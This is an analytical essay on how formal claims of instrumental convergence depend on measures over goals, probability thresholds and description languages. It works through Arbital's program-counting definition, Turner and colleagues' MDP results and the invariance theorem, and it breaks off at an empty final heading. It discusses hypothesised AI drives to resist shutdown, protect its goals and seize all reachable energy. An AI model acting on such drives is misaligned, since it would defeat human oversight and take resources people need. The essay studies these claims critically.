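# How formal results on instrumental convergence depend on probability thresholds and description languages

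## What a formal claim of instrumental convergence has to specify

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps. An agent is any system that chooses its actions by what it expects them to bring about. It values its final goals for their own sake and pursues its instrumental goals because they serve the final ones. A machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that makes paperclips have very different final goals, but both would get further with more energy and more time before anyone switches them off. People who worry about advanced AI care about the claim because it would let them predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its goals, and because some of that behaviour, such as resistance to shutdown, would be dangerous.

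### The informal thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted. These include improving themselves, protecting themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their goals from being changed. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so by its own standard it should stop people from turning it off. He argued that resources matter because having more of them helps with "almost all goals".

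A claim about "almost all" cases allows exceptions, and Omohundro gave some. One is a machine whose goal is to maximise how long its stored goal has the value zero. That machine does best by overwriting the goal it started with.

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A few lines earlier, he described them more strongly as useful for "almost any final goal". He allowed for final goals as odd as counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

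Neither author says what fraction of goals he means or how to count them. Ten thousand goals are a wide range but a negligible fraction of a set of billions. "Almost any" suggests a fraction close to one. But there are infinitely many ways to assign numbers to even three outcomes, and a fraction of an infinite set is undefined until someone specifies how to weight its members.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) quotes later authors who still write loosely of "a wide variety", "a wide range" or "almost any" goal. He also points out that Bostrom's sentence claims both that certain things would raise the chance of success for many goals and that many agents would actually pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would still not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.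 Formal work can account for this example by defining a "goal" to include everything the agent cares about, including its scruples. It then has to establish what share of these complete goals favours the robbery, which is harder to guess.

### One choice, several shares

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, an agent might assign 1 to a cup of tea, 0.5 to a cup of coffee and 0 to a cup of cocoa. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent compares options by their expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin toss between tea and cocoa has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as a certain coffee.

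An agent is on a street between a tea house, which serves only tea, and a café, where it can choose between coffee and cocoa. Going to the café stands for "stay switched on" or "gather resources" because it leads to more options. If all possible goals are grouped by favourite drink and each favourite counts equally, the café is best for 2/3 of goals. Changing the weights changes this share, even if the street, the drinks and the agent's competence stay the same. If tea gets half the weight and the other two drinks a quarter each, the café's share drops to 1/2. If tea gets 60%, the café's share drops to 40%, and anyone looking for a convergent strategy would have to choose the tea house.

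A measure over goals determines how much each goal counts. It is one of six things a formal claim has to specify, and changing any of them can change the share or the verdict.

| To be fixed | Choice behind the 2/3 | A different choice | Share for the café |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set of goals | every ranking of three drinks, without ties | no goal puts cocoa first | 1/2 |
| Measure over goals | all rankings count equally | tea-first goals carry half the weight | 1/2 |
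| Threshold | more than one half: convergent | at least 90%: not convergent | still 2/3 |
| Outcome description | tea, coffee, cocoa | tea, "milky drink" | 1/2 |
| Class of strategies | go to the café | go to the café and order coffee | 1/3 |
| Environment | the agent picks its drink at the café | a coin toss picks it | 1/3, for goals with the values 1, 0.9 and 0 in any order |

With the coin toss, an agent that gives tea 1 or 0.9 does better at the tea house, because the other two numbers average at most 0.5. Only an agent that gives tea 0 prefers the café, and that happens in two of the six possible orders, whereas a majority of the orders favored the café when the agent could choose later.

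A threshold is the share of goals a strategy must serve before a definition counts it as convergent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) reads "most" as more likely than not, a threshold of one half. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, sets the threshold at 90% and calls the figure arbitrary. If all favourites count equally, a café with n drinks is the best choice for n/(n+1) of the goals, so it passes Tarsney's threshold with two drinks but needs nine to reach 90%.

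A formal claim has to define its class of strategies carefully. Arbital divides all possible strategies into a class X and the rest, and asks whether the best strategy for most goals lies in X. X must therefore contain the best strategy, not just one that beats doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco gets the traveller there, but so does a $400 ticket, and the traveller keeps the difference. The claim also depends on how broad X is. "Acquire resources" is so general that the opposite policy is unlikely to be best, whereas "acquire resources by mining with pickaxes" will probably lose to some better method. If X contains every strategy, the share of goals whose best strategy lies in X is 1 under any measure, but the claim then predicts nothing about which strategies will be best.

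Bostrom says that gathering resources may not benefit an agent that lacks efficient technology for doing so, or one that arrives after its rivals have taken everything within reach. A formal claim therefore also has to specify a measure over situations, which his phrase "wide range of situations" does not provide. Tarsney argues that the existing theorems give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations, because they assume fairly specific kinds of both.

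Counting the permutations of a goal gives a share without requiring weights for particular outcomes. A permutation assigns the same numbers to the outcomes in a different order. For example, if a goal gives tea 1, coffee 0.5 and cocoa 0, swapping tea and coffee gives tea 0.5, coffee 1 and cocoa 0. Three drinks allow six arrangements, which together form the orbit of the goal. Tea has the highest number in two of them and one of the café's drinks does in the other four, so the café gets 2/3 of the orbit for any three distinct numbers.

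A probability distribution over goals is symmetric if it stays the same under every permutation of outcomes. Every symmetric distribution without ties gives the café a probability of 2/3. Tarsney argues for symmetry on the grounds that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to treat one outcome differently from another. This is a fair description of ignorance, but it doesn't show that the goals of actual systems are distributed evenly over the drinks. Arbital makes a related point by treating convergence as a property of the space of possible agents, not a forecast of what a laboratory will build.

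### States, rewards and discounting

The café agent makes its choice and receives one final outcome, but much of the formal literature studies agents that act in a sequence of steps. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

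The street example is a small MDP with five states. From "street" the agent can move to "tea" or "counter", and from "counter" to "coffee" or "cocoa". The three drink states are terminal, meaning an agent that enters one stays there forever. A policy assigns one action to every state, for instance "from the street go to the counter, from the counter go to cocoa". A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends in that state.

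Rewards that arrive later count for less. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its face value, so at γ = 0.9 a reward two steps away counts for 0.81. Let tea have reward 0.8, coffee 1, and everything else 0. The agent can reach tea in one step and stay, which is worth

0.8 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.8 × γ/(1−γ).

Coffee takes two steps and is worth γ²/(1−γ). It is the better choice exactly when γ is above 0.8. The same reward function therefore has different best policies at different discount rates, so a claim about such an agent's "goal" is incomplete unless it also includes the discount rate.

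The share of reward functions for which moving to the counter is best depends on γ. Suppose the five rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. When γ is close to 1, the delay hardly matters, so the agent compares tea with the better of coffee and cocoa, and moving to the counter is best for about 2/3 of reward functions. When γ is close to 0, the agent looks one step ahead and compares tea with standing at the counter, so the share is about 1/2. Turner and colleagues likewise note that the two moves they compare in their own example are equally likely to be best when γ is 0 and rewards follow the same distribution in every state. They also observe that what optimal policies "tend" to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about the reward function, and their definition of "most" avoids this problem by comparing permutations of those beliefs.

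### Goals as programs

Permutations give equal weight to every assignment of the same numbers. Another approach gives more weight to goals that are simple to state, which requires a measure of simplicity. Arbital writes each goal as a program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a utility. A program's length in bits is the number of binary digits needed to write it. The Python line `return paperclips` has 17 characters, or 136 bits at eight bits per character.

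A programming language is universal if it can be used to write an interpreter for any other language, meaning a program that runs programs written in that language. Python is universal, given unlimited memory, but the input language of a pocket calculator is not, because no sequence of sums will run a Python program. The translation overhead from one universal language to another is the length of such an interpreter in bits.

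Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, in a stated universal language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because `print("0"*1000000)` produces it in 18 characters. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings of that length. Among strings of any fixed length, fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The complexity of a goal is the complexity of its utility function. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so anyone who uses it in a definition will be unable to calculate most of the values.

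A simplicity prior is a measure over goals that gives a program of k bits the weight 2⁻ᵏ. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 13-bit program gets an eighth of that. If every string of bits were a valid program, the 2ᵏ programs of each length k would have a combined weight of 1, so the total over all lengths would be infinite. The usual construction therefore allows only languages in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at or below 1.

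In the street example, a small language could have three programs: 0 for the goal that ranks tea first, 10 for coffee and 11 for cocoa. The simplicity prior gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The choice of codes alone therefore produces the uneven weights that lowered the café's probability to one half.

### Two meanings of "description language"

The word "description" can refer to two languages in these definitions, and Arbital has a separate symbol for each. One is the language in which people describe outcomes, and the other is the programming language in which they write goals. Arbital's informal phrase "compactly describable goals" doesn't distinguish between them, although the length of a program depends on both. `return paperclips` is short only because the description of the outcome already contains an entry for the number of paperclips. If the description lists the position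 of every particle instead, the same goal needs code that can recognise a paperclip, and 136 bits will not be enough, even though the programming language is the same.

The outcome language determines which goals an agent can have. An agent whose vocabulary has one term for both coffee and cocoa cannot prefer either to the other, and no choice of programming language can add that preference. A finer vocabulary makes more goals possible. If it distinguishes cocoa with sugar from cocoa without, the café offers three of the four outcomes, and equal counting gives it a share of 3/4. If it also makes this distinction for tea and coffee, the café offers four of the six outcomes, and its share returns to 2/3. The effect of extra detail on the larger menu's share therefore depends on which outcomes it subdivides.

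The choice of programming language affects the lengths of the goals' programs, and so the goals' weights, but not which goals are in the set, provided the language can express them all. If the miniature language instead assigns its one-bit program to cocoa and a two-bit program to tea, the café's share under the simplicity prior rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

Arbital's definition depends on two languages, one for writing goals as programs and one for describing outcomes. It suggests Turing machines or a stripped-down Python 2 for the programs, but specifies only "some language" for the outcomes. Neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues write goals as programs, so of these two languages, only the one for outcomes matters to their results. Turner and colleagues describe outcomes as states of an MDP, and Tarsney describes them as final outcomes of a decision tree.

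## A definition with a 90% threshold and programs of 20 to 1,000 bits

The wiki Arbital defines instrumental convergence by counting programs, and it gives numbers for the minimum program length, the maximum length and the threshold. The article doesn't name its author. The Social Science Research Council's citation of Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, and gives the year as 2025. The text is older, since it describes machine learning "as of 2016". *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, dates the wiki's main articles to about 2015 to 2017. Arbital's makers gave up the wiki in 2017, and LessWrong later moved the public articles to its own site.

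### The definition step by step

Arbital calls its definition a "semiformalization". It has six steps.

1. Consider utility functions that take an outcome, described in some language, and return a rational number. A program must be able to compute that number in a realistic amount of time.
2. Require the utility function, and the agent's beliefs about which policies lead to which outcomes, to be regular enough that a realistic search can find policies with high expected utility.
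3. Choose a simple programming language, such as the language of Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape) or Python 2 without most of its libraries.
4. Choose a simple way of writing its programs as strings of bits.
5. Take all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, and keep only those that run fast enough and allow such a search.
6. Set the threshold at 90%. If at least 90% of the remaining programs seem to have their best findable policies in a class X, call X instrumentally convergent.

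The search requirement excludes some very short programs, such as one that returns the hash of an outcome's description. This program is fast, but a hash function turns its input into a number that looks random, so knowing the utility of one outcome doesn't help predict the utility of similar ones. An agent with this utility function couldn't plan towards a high score.

X does not have to appear in the program. `return paperclips` contains no reference to energy, but an agent that maximises paperclips would still want energy. Arbital compares this to air travel, where everyone on a plane bought a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets.

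The word "findable" makes the share depend on the agent's ability as well as its goal. Arbital predicts more convergence among more capable agents. For example, two strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, which each have their own quirks.

The Arbital article's test is whether, given our beliefs about the universe, "in an intuitive sense it sure looks like" the share is at least 90%. The article doesn't calculate the share, and none of the calculations below appear in it, though they follow from its definition.

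There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ strings of 20 to 1,000 bits, which is too many to check, but a random sample of 1,000 programs would be enough to estimate a share near 90% to within about two percentage points. The main obstacle is working out, for each program in the sample, what a very capable agent with that goal would do.

Arbital considers four goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, and filling the galaxies with happy beings. It argues that all four favour efficient ways of transporting matter and energy. Even if someone had drawn these goals at random, four successes out of four would be weak evidence that at least 90% of goals do, because they would occur 13% of the time if the true share were only 60%. Rejecting every share below 90% at the usual 5% significance level would take 29 successes in a row. The four goals are also ones that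 a person thought of and could name in a few words, so they are not a random sample.

Arbital gives no reason for choosing 20 bits, 1,000 bits or 90%. A brief search found no published discussion of these numbers. The LessWrong copy of Arbital's article, last edited on 7 September 2026, still contains the sentence with the 90% threshold.

### Most programs are about as long as the limit allows

Suppose that every string of bits is a valid program and passes the filter. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so each additional bit doubles the number. There are 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 2²⁰ strings of 20 to 1,000 bits, and almost exactly half of them (2¹⁰⁰⁰) have the full 1,000 bits. About 99.9% have 991 bits or more. The lower bound hardly matters, because raising it from 20 to 900 would remove fewer than one string in 10³⁰.

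The share of programs for which a strategy is best can depend heavily on the upper limit on program length. If the limit rises from 1,000 to 1,010 bits, the original strings make up only 1/1,024 of the new set. A strategy could therefore be best for every program of up to 1,000 bits but for less than 0.1% of programs of up to 1,010 bits. There is no particular reason to expect such a sudden change, but we can infer almost nothing about the share at a slightly higher limit from the share at one limit alone.

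A simplicity prior gives each k-bit program a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so the programs of each length have the same combined weight. There are 981 lengths from 20 to 1,000 bits, so each gets 1/981 of the total, or about 0.1%. Because every string is a program, the total would be infinite without the upper limit.

| Share of the total weight | Every program counts equally | A k-bit program has weight 2⁻ᵏ |
| --- | --- | --- |
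| Programs of exactly 1,000 bits | 50% | 0.1% |
| Programs of 991 to 1,000 bits | 99.9% | 1% |
| Programs of 20 to 500 bits | about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 49% |
| Programs of 20 to 1,000 bits, after the limit rises to 2,000 | about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 49.5% |

The choice between these measures can change whether a strategy passes the 90% threshold. Suppose a strategy is best for 96% of the programs of each length up to 1,000 bits, and for 86% of the programs of each length from 1,001 to 2,000 bits. If the maximum length is 1,000 bits, the strategy passes under both measures. If the maximum is 2,000 bits, its share is 86% when every program counts equally and 91% under the simplicity prior, so it passes only under the simplicity prior.

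The Arbital article doesn't specify a measure over programs, although "take all programs" suggests that each counts equally. Another draft, in LessWrong's record of the article's edits, describes a utility function "randomly drawn from some measure over a computational language" but doesn't specify the measure either. The drafts also differ on whether convergence concerns "most goals" or "most compactly describable goals".

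At eight bits per character, 1,000 bits is 125 characters of Python. That is plenty to describe a goal about paperclips, but it is enough to describe a civilisation of happy beings only if the language for describing outcomes already has a term for happiness. Arbital's fourth example may therefore fall outside the set of goals in Arbital's own definition. Most goals that include everything an agent cares about, such as its moral objections to robbing banks, would also fall outside it. A limit of 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters, would include some of them.

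### Padding turns counting into a simplicity prior

So far, every bit of a program has affected what it does, but in many languages some bits do nothing. Suppose a computer reads a string from left to right, stops when it has read a complete program, and ignores the rest. It then runs the same 10-bit program for every string that begins with those ten bits. One in 1,024 of the 1,000-bit strings does, because the other 990 bits can be anything. In general, a k-bit program accounts for about 2⁻ᵏ of the long strings. Someone who counts every string equally therefore gives programs the weights of a simplicity prior, even without choosing one.

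Something similar happens in both of the languages Arbital suggests. A Turing machine's table of instructions can have entries that the machine never reaches, and these can contain anything. Python ignores whatever follows a `#` on a line. A 1,000-bit program has 125 characters, and `return paperclips` uses 17, which leaves room for a `#` and 107 more. With 95 printable characters available for each of those 107 positions, there are about 4 × 10²¹¹ programs of exactly 1,000 bits that all maximise paperclips.

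`return staples` is three characters shorter than `return paperclips`, which leaves room for three more characters of comment and so gives it 95³, or 857,375, times as many padded versions. This difference comes only from the shorter name, not from anything that makes staples a more likely goal for an agent. Each additional character in the working part of a program divides its number of padded versions by 95, whereas a simplicity prior at eight bits per character would divide its weight by 256. Python comments therefore produce a somewhat milder preference for short programs than that prior does. A different programming language would give the short names to different goals and so change the goals' weights.

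Padding makes the upper limit less important. If the limit rises from 1,000 to 2,000 bits in a language that ignores trailing bits, the programs already in the set keep the same weights relative to each other, because the number of padded versions of each grows by the same factor. New programs with long working parts also enter, but each has a tiny weight. The weights 2⁻ᵏ in such a language add up to at most 1, so programs with working parts above some length have a negligible total weight, though that length may be more than 1,000 bits.

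The lower limit doesn't exclude short programs either. Arbital doesn't explain the 20-bit minimum, which may be meant to keep out trivial programs. A 5-bit program followed by 995 ignored bits still meets the minimum, and 1/32 of all 1,000-bit strings begin with that program.

Trivial programs matter because some of them express no preferences. `return 0` gives every outcome the same utility, so all policies tie for best. It runs quickly, and any search will find a best policy, so it passes the filter. It has about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as many padded versions as `return paperclips`. Arbital doesn't specify how to treat ties. If a tie doesn't count in a strategy's favour, and programs like this make up more than 10% of the filtered set, no strategy can reach 90%, however useful it is to agents that have preferences.

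The natural fix is to remove such programs and count each distinct goal once. This would also deal with programs such as `return 2*paperclips`, which Arbital counts separately from `return paperclips` even though doubling every utility doesn't change which policy has the highest expected utility. The fix is hard to carry out because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function.

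Counting each distinct goal once would also change which goals make up most of the total. The paperclip goal would go from some 10²¹¹ entries to one. Most of the remaining goals would have no short program, because there are far more ways to fill 125 characters than 17. A typical goal would contain hundreds of bits of arbitrary detail, such as a table of exact weights for many different materials. Intuitions about paperclips and diamonds may carry over to a goal like this, since most materials take energy to produce, but Arbital's examples don't test whether they do. The examples are much better evidence about the share under padding, where short programs account for most of the entries, than about the share of distinct goals.

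### The threshold and the breadth of the strategy

Arbital uses the 90% threshold inconsistently. Its caveats describe convergence as a claim about "a majority of cases" and also about "the vast majority of possible goals". Tarsney's phrase for convergence, a "default tendency" for agents with "most possible final goals", contains no percentage either.

The 90% threshold matters most when an argument combines several strategies. Arbital lists many candidates, including acquiring matter and energy, ensuring that agents with similar goals survive, learning about the world, improving technology and thinking more effectively. Arguments about the danger of AI often depend on one agent doing several of these things. If each strategy is convergent at 90%, each can fail for up to 10% of goals, and those goals may differ between strategies. Two strategies are therefore guaranteed to occur together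 for only 80% of goals.

| Threshold | Exceptions allowed for one strategy | Goals sure to favour both of two strategies | Goals sure to favour all of five strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 95% |

The real overlap is probably larger than in these worst cases, because a goal that benefits from more energy is likely to benefit from better technology too. But an argument that combines two convergent strategies needs separate support for the overlap when the threshold is one half, and mostly doesn't when it is 99%.

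A broader class of strategies meets any given threshold more easily. Suppose "acquire resources" is best for 95% of goals, and there are ten mutually exclusive ways to do it, each best for the same number of goals. "Acquire resources" then meets a 90% threshold but not a 99% one. Each specific way, such as "mine with pickaxes", is best for only 9.5% of goals, so it fails to meet even a 50% threshold.

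"Acquire resources" can also mean more than one thing. Arbital describes a player who has to choose, at the start of a very complicated game, between "Gather more resources later" and "Never gather any more resources later". Almost every goal favours the first option, because picking up a single piece of wire counts as gathering resources. Elsewhere, Arbital discusses agents that use every joule of energy within reach, a much narrower class that would threaten people who need some of that energy. Even if 99% of agents gathered some resources, it would not follow that even 50% would use all the energy they could reach.

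### Exceptions and rival strategies

Arbital describes convergence as a default that allows exceptions. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors won't use superconducting cables. Someone who loves a particular oak tree won't cut it down for wood, even if most other goals would favour doing so.

The main exception for resources is an unusual agent whose utility function penalises large effects on the world and whose other goals need only a limited effort in a limited region of space and time. According to Arbital, such an agent would gather only the minimum it needs. It would still choose "Gather more resources later" in the imagined game, so it is an exception only to the claim about using everything within reach.

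Without the penalty, a limited task is not enough to stop an agent from seeking more resources. Arbital gives a sufficient condition for an agent to want every joule: for every plan, another plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. Even an agent whose only task is to keep one button pressed may meet this condition. If a plan succeeds with probability 0.999, the agent may be able to raise this to 0.9999 by using the mass and energy of another star to protect and repair the button. The same applies to an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips, since it can always guard them better or count them again.

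Arbital argues that most utility functions in a simple language would not have both properties, so most would not lead an agent to use fewer resources. Padding supports the first claim because `return (paperclips>9)-impact` is nine characters longer than `return paperclips>9`, which reduces its number of padded versions by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁷. This assumes that the outcome language has a word for "impact". Without one, the program would be even longer. But the argument only shows that one kind of exception is rare. To reach 90%, all exceptions together must stay below 10%, including agents that are indifferent between all outcomes and agents with goals nobody has thought of.

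A claim about X also has to hold when X is compared with every policy outside it. The claim about the $20,000 plane ticket failed this test, and nobody can list every policy. Arbital gets around this by setting a minimum. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and using all the matter it reached. A very capable agent would make at least that many, whichever plan it chose, so it would choose a plan that avoids gathering resources only if it expected that plan to produce more. Arbital finds it unlikely that any such plan would produce 10⁶⁰.

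The same comparison can count against a proposed strategy. Trading with humans and respecting their property would produce more paperclips than doing nothing. But if no such plan seems able to produce 10⁵⁵ paperclips, while seizing everything does, Arbital rejects respect for property as a convergent strategy, at least until someone finds a lawful plan that does better.

Both arguments compare plans for one goal at a time. Arbital extends the argument about resources to diamonds, the button and happy lives by supposing that the same stars could yield a similarly enormous amount of each. To support a claim about a share of goals, the comparison has to favor the same strategy for most of the filtered programs. At a threshold of 90%, a claim that a strategy is convergent fails if a rival strategy does better for more than a tenth of those programs, even if the rival makes fewer paperclips.

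## What a change of programming language can do to a share

A program's length depends on its programming language, so any share of goals weighted by program length does too. A standard theorem limits how far lengths can differ between two universal languages. *Law without law* (2017), a paper that tries to derive physics from the theory of program length, describes the usual practice as citing the theorem, picking any universal machine and defining everything in terms of it. This is reasonable for very long programs but not for a share with a threshold, because the theorem allows a strategy to be best for 90% of goals in one language and for less than 0.1% in another.

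### The invariance theorem

For two universal languages U and V, the translation constant c is the length in bits of an interpreter for V written in U. In U, this interpreter followed by a V program produces the same output as the program alone does in V.

Suppose the shortest V program for some object has k bits. The interpreter followed by that program is a U program for the same object, and it has k + c bits. The shortest U program can't be longer than this, so

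complexity in U ≤ complexity in V + c.

V can also imitate U using d extra bits, which gives the same inequality with the languages swapped. An object's complexities in the two languages therefore differ by at most the larger of c and d. This is the invariance theorem, which Müller proves the same way in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. The theorem is strong because c and d are the same for every object.

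A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a film of a billion bits. Müller notes that it does matter for short strings, which he says are common in artificial intelligence and physics. A goal such as `return paperclips`, whose program is 136 bits, is a short string, and the constant is larger than the goal's whole complexity.

### From lengths to shares

Translating a program from V to U adds c bits, which multiplies its weight under a simplicity prior by 2⁻ᶜ. Doing this for every program in a set of goals gives

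weight in U ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × weight in V.

The weight in U can be higher because U may have shorter programs of its own for the same goals.

To see how low a share can fall, suppose that using all the energy within reach is the best strategy for 90% of goals in V, and that the weights of V's programs add up to 1. Define U so that it first reads ten bits of its input. If all ten are zero, it runs the rest as a V program. Otherwise it stops and outputs one fixed goal for which the strategy isn't best, such as making ten paperclips with as little effect on the world as possible.

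U is universal because it can run any V program after ten zeros, so imitating V takes ten bits. Of the 1,024 possible openings, 1,023 lead to the fixed goal, so that goal has weight 1,023/1,024. V's goals together have the remaining 1/1,024. The strategy's share in U is 0.9/1,024, or about 0.09%, which is exactly the minimum under the inequality. If the fixed goal favours the strategy instead, the share is 99.99%.

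The weights in a universal language actually add up to less than 1, because some programs never finish. The lower total makes the example slightly more extreme. If V's weights add up to 1/2, the strategy's share in U is about 0.04%.

Switching to another universal language can therefore make a claim that a share is "at least 90%" false, but not a claim that it is "not zero". "Not zero" is a very weak claim, though. Even "never gather any resources" has a share above zero in every universal language, because someone can write a program for a goal that rewards exactly that. Similarly, a strategy has a share below 100% in every universal language if a program can express even one exception to the strategy.

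A second bound comes from the number of extra bits, d, that V needs to imitate U. Goals that don't favour the strategy have a weight of 10% in V. This is at least 2⁻ᵈ times their weight in U, so their weight in U is at most 2ᵈ × 10%. When d is 2, that limit is 40%, so the strategy's share in U is at least 60%. The table combines both bounds for a strategy with a share of 90% in V, again assuming that the weights in each language add up to 1.

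| Translation cost in each direction | Share in U is at least | Share in U is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bit | 80% | 95% |
| 2 bits | 60% | 97.5% |
| 3 bits | 20% | 98.8% |
| 4 bits | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| 10 bits | 0.09% | 99.99% |

With a cost of three bits, the theorem no longer guarantees even a majority.

### Programs that leave the window

The inequality for weights assumes that every translated program is still included. Arbital's definition includes only programs of 20 to 1,000 bits, so some translations are too long. For example, if translation adds ten bits, a V program of 991 bits becomes a U program of 1,001 bits and is excluded.

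If every string is a program and each counts equally, about 99.9% of V's programs have at least 991 bits, so almost all of them drop out. A strategy could be best for 90% of the programs in V's window but for none of those with 990 bits or fewer. Its share would be zero in the U of the ten-bit example. So with a fixed maximum length, a change of language can turn a nonzero share into zero.

Padding mostly prevents this. If V ignores trailing bits, a goal's 136-bit program has a 146-bit working part when translated into U, which leaves 854 bits for padding instead of 864. The goal's weight falls by a factor of 1,024, as it would under a simplicity prior, but the goal stays in the window. Only goals whose shortest working part exceeds 990 bits drop out, and they already had very little weight.

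### Translation costs of real languages

John Tromp designed a language with very short interpreters. His *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006) encodes the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program is a function, as strings of bits. The shortest complete program, 0010, returns its input unchanged. The language's self-interpreter, a program that runs other programs in the same language, is 232 bits long, according to the notes on Tromp's entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs.

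Other interpreters are longer. In *34-byte Universal Machine*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Megill gives a length of 272 bits for a universal machine that Tromp wrote in a language with only two commands, and 5,495 bits for the universal Turing machine in Roger Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind*.

A self-interpreter's length is only a rough guide to how many bits translating between two different languages adds, since a language can run its own programs without an interpreter. Programmers have also written interpreters for other languages in binary lambda calculus. The one for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight commands, is 893 bits long, and one for a full version of Lisp is 163,654 bits long.

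| Interpreter | Length in bits | Longest program that still fits in 1,000 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary lambda calculus, in itself | 232 | 768 bits |
| Tromp's two-command language, in itself | 272 | 728 bits |
| Brainfuck, in binary lambda calculus | 893 | 107 bits |
| Penrose's universal Turing machine | 5,495 | none |
| Lisp, in binary lambda calculus | 163,654 | none |

The 107 bits left after the Brainfuck interpreter are 29 too few for a program as long as `return paperclips`.

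Without a maximum program length, if one language needs 232 bits to imitate the other, the first bound turns a share of 90% into a guaranteed minimum of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The second bound is no more helpful. If V needs 232 bits to imitate U, a share of 90% in U is guaranteed only when the exceptions in V have a total weight of at most 0.1 × 2⁻²³². The program `return (paperclips>9)-impact`, which expresses one exception to the claim about using all the energy within reach, has 28 characters, or 224 bits. Its weight is therefore 2⁻²²⁴, which is 2,560 times the limit.

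These are worst cases. Nobody designed Python or Lisp so that most of its short programs would specify one unusual goal, and a strategy may well have similar shares in both languages. But the invariance theorem is no evidence that the shares are similar. To find out, someone would have to estimate the share in each language separately.

### The share of programs that halt

Theorists have studied a simpler share, the fraction of programs that eventually stop. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider Turing machines whose tape has a left end and is infinite to the right. A program with n states specifies, for each state and each symbol (0 or 1), what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. One extra state means "halt". There are (4(n+1))²ⁿ such programs, and each counts equally.

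In a program with very many states, almost every early step leads to a state the machine hasn't visited before. Half of the possible instructions for a new state move left and half move right, so the machine's position follows a random walk. A random walk that starts at the left end eventually steps off it with probability 1. As the number of states n grows, the share of programs that fall off the tape before they halt or repeat a state therefore approaches 100%.

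Whether almost all programs halt depends on whether falling off the tape counts as halting. The share that halts approaches 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. On a tape that is infinite in both directions there is no end to fall off, so the proof doesn't apply, and Hamkins and Miasnikov leave that case open. They give a similar example for C++. If files with syntax errors count as programs that do nothing, then almost every program does nothing, because far more strings of characters contain syntax errors than don't.

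Arbital suggests Turing machines as one possible language for goals, so these conventions could affect its shares too. On a one-way tape, almost every large program falls off the end of the tape after reading a short first part of the outcome's description. If what the machine has written by then counts as the utility, almost all goals ignore most of the outcome. If such programs don't count as goals, the share depends on the rare programs that remain.

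In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) look for results that depend less on conventions. They consider only "optimal" machines, meaning those for which the complexity of any string exceeds its complexity on any other machine by at most a constant. Even this condition, which builds in the invariance theorem, doesn't fix the share of programs that halt. Adding one bit to every program can change the share while keeping the machine optimal. For example, a new machine can require a 0 in front of every old program and run forever on strings that begin with 1. If the old machine's share repeatedly came close to 60% as the maximum program length grew, the new machine's share repeatedly comes close to 30%. If the new machine instead halts at once on strings that begin with 1, its share repeatedly comes close to 80%.

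Letting the maximum program length grow until the share settles won't always avoid an arbitrary choice of maximum, because some shares never settle. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that on every optimal machine, the share of programs up to n bits that halt has no limit as n grows. Their proof doesn't cover Arbital's goals, which are programs that run in a realistic time.

Some of their results hold on every optimal machine. For example, any algorithm that tries to predict which programs halt fails on a share of them that stays above some positive number once the maximum program length is large enough. Other results depend on the machine, such as those about algorithms that may decline to answer but never answer wrongly. On some optimal machines, for any small share you name, such an algorithm can leave at most that share of programs unanswered at infinitely many maximum lengths. On other optimal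 machines, no such algorithm can do this.

### An intelligence score with the same problem

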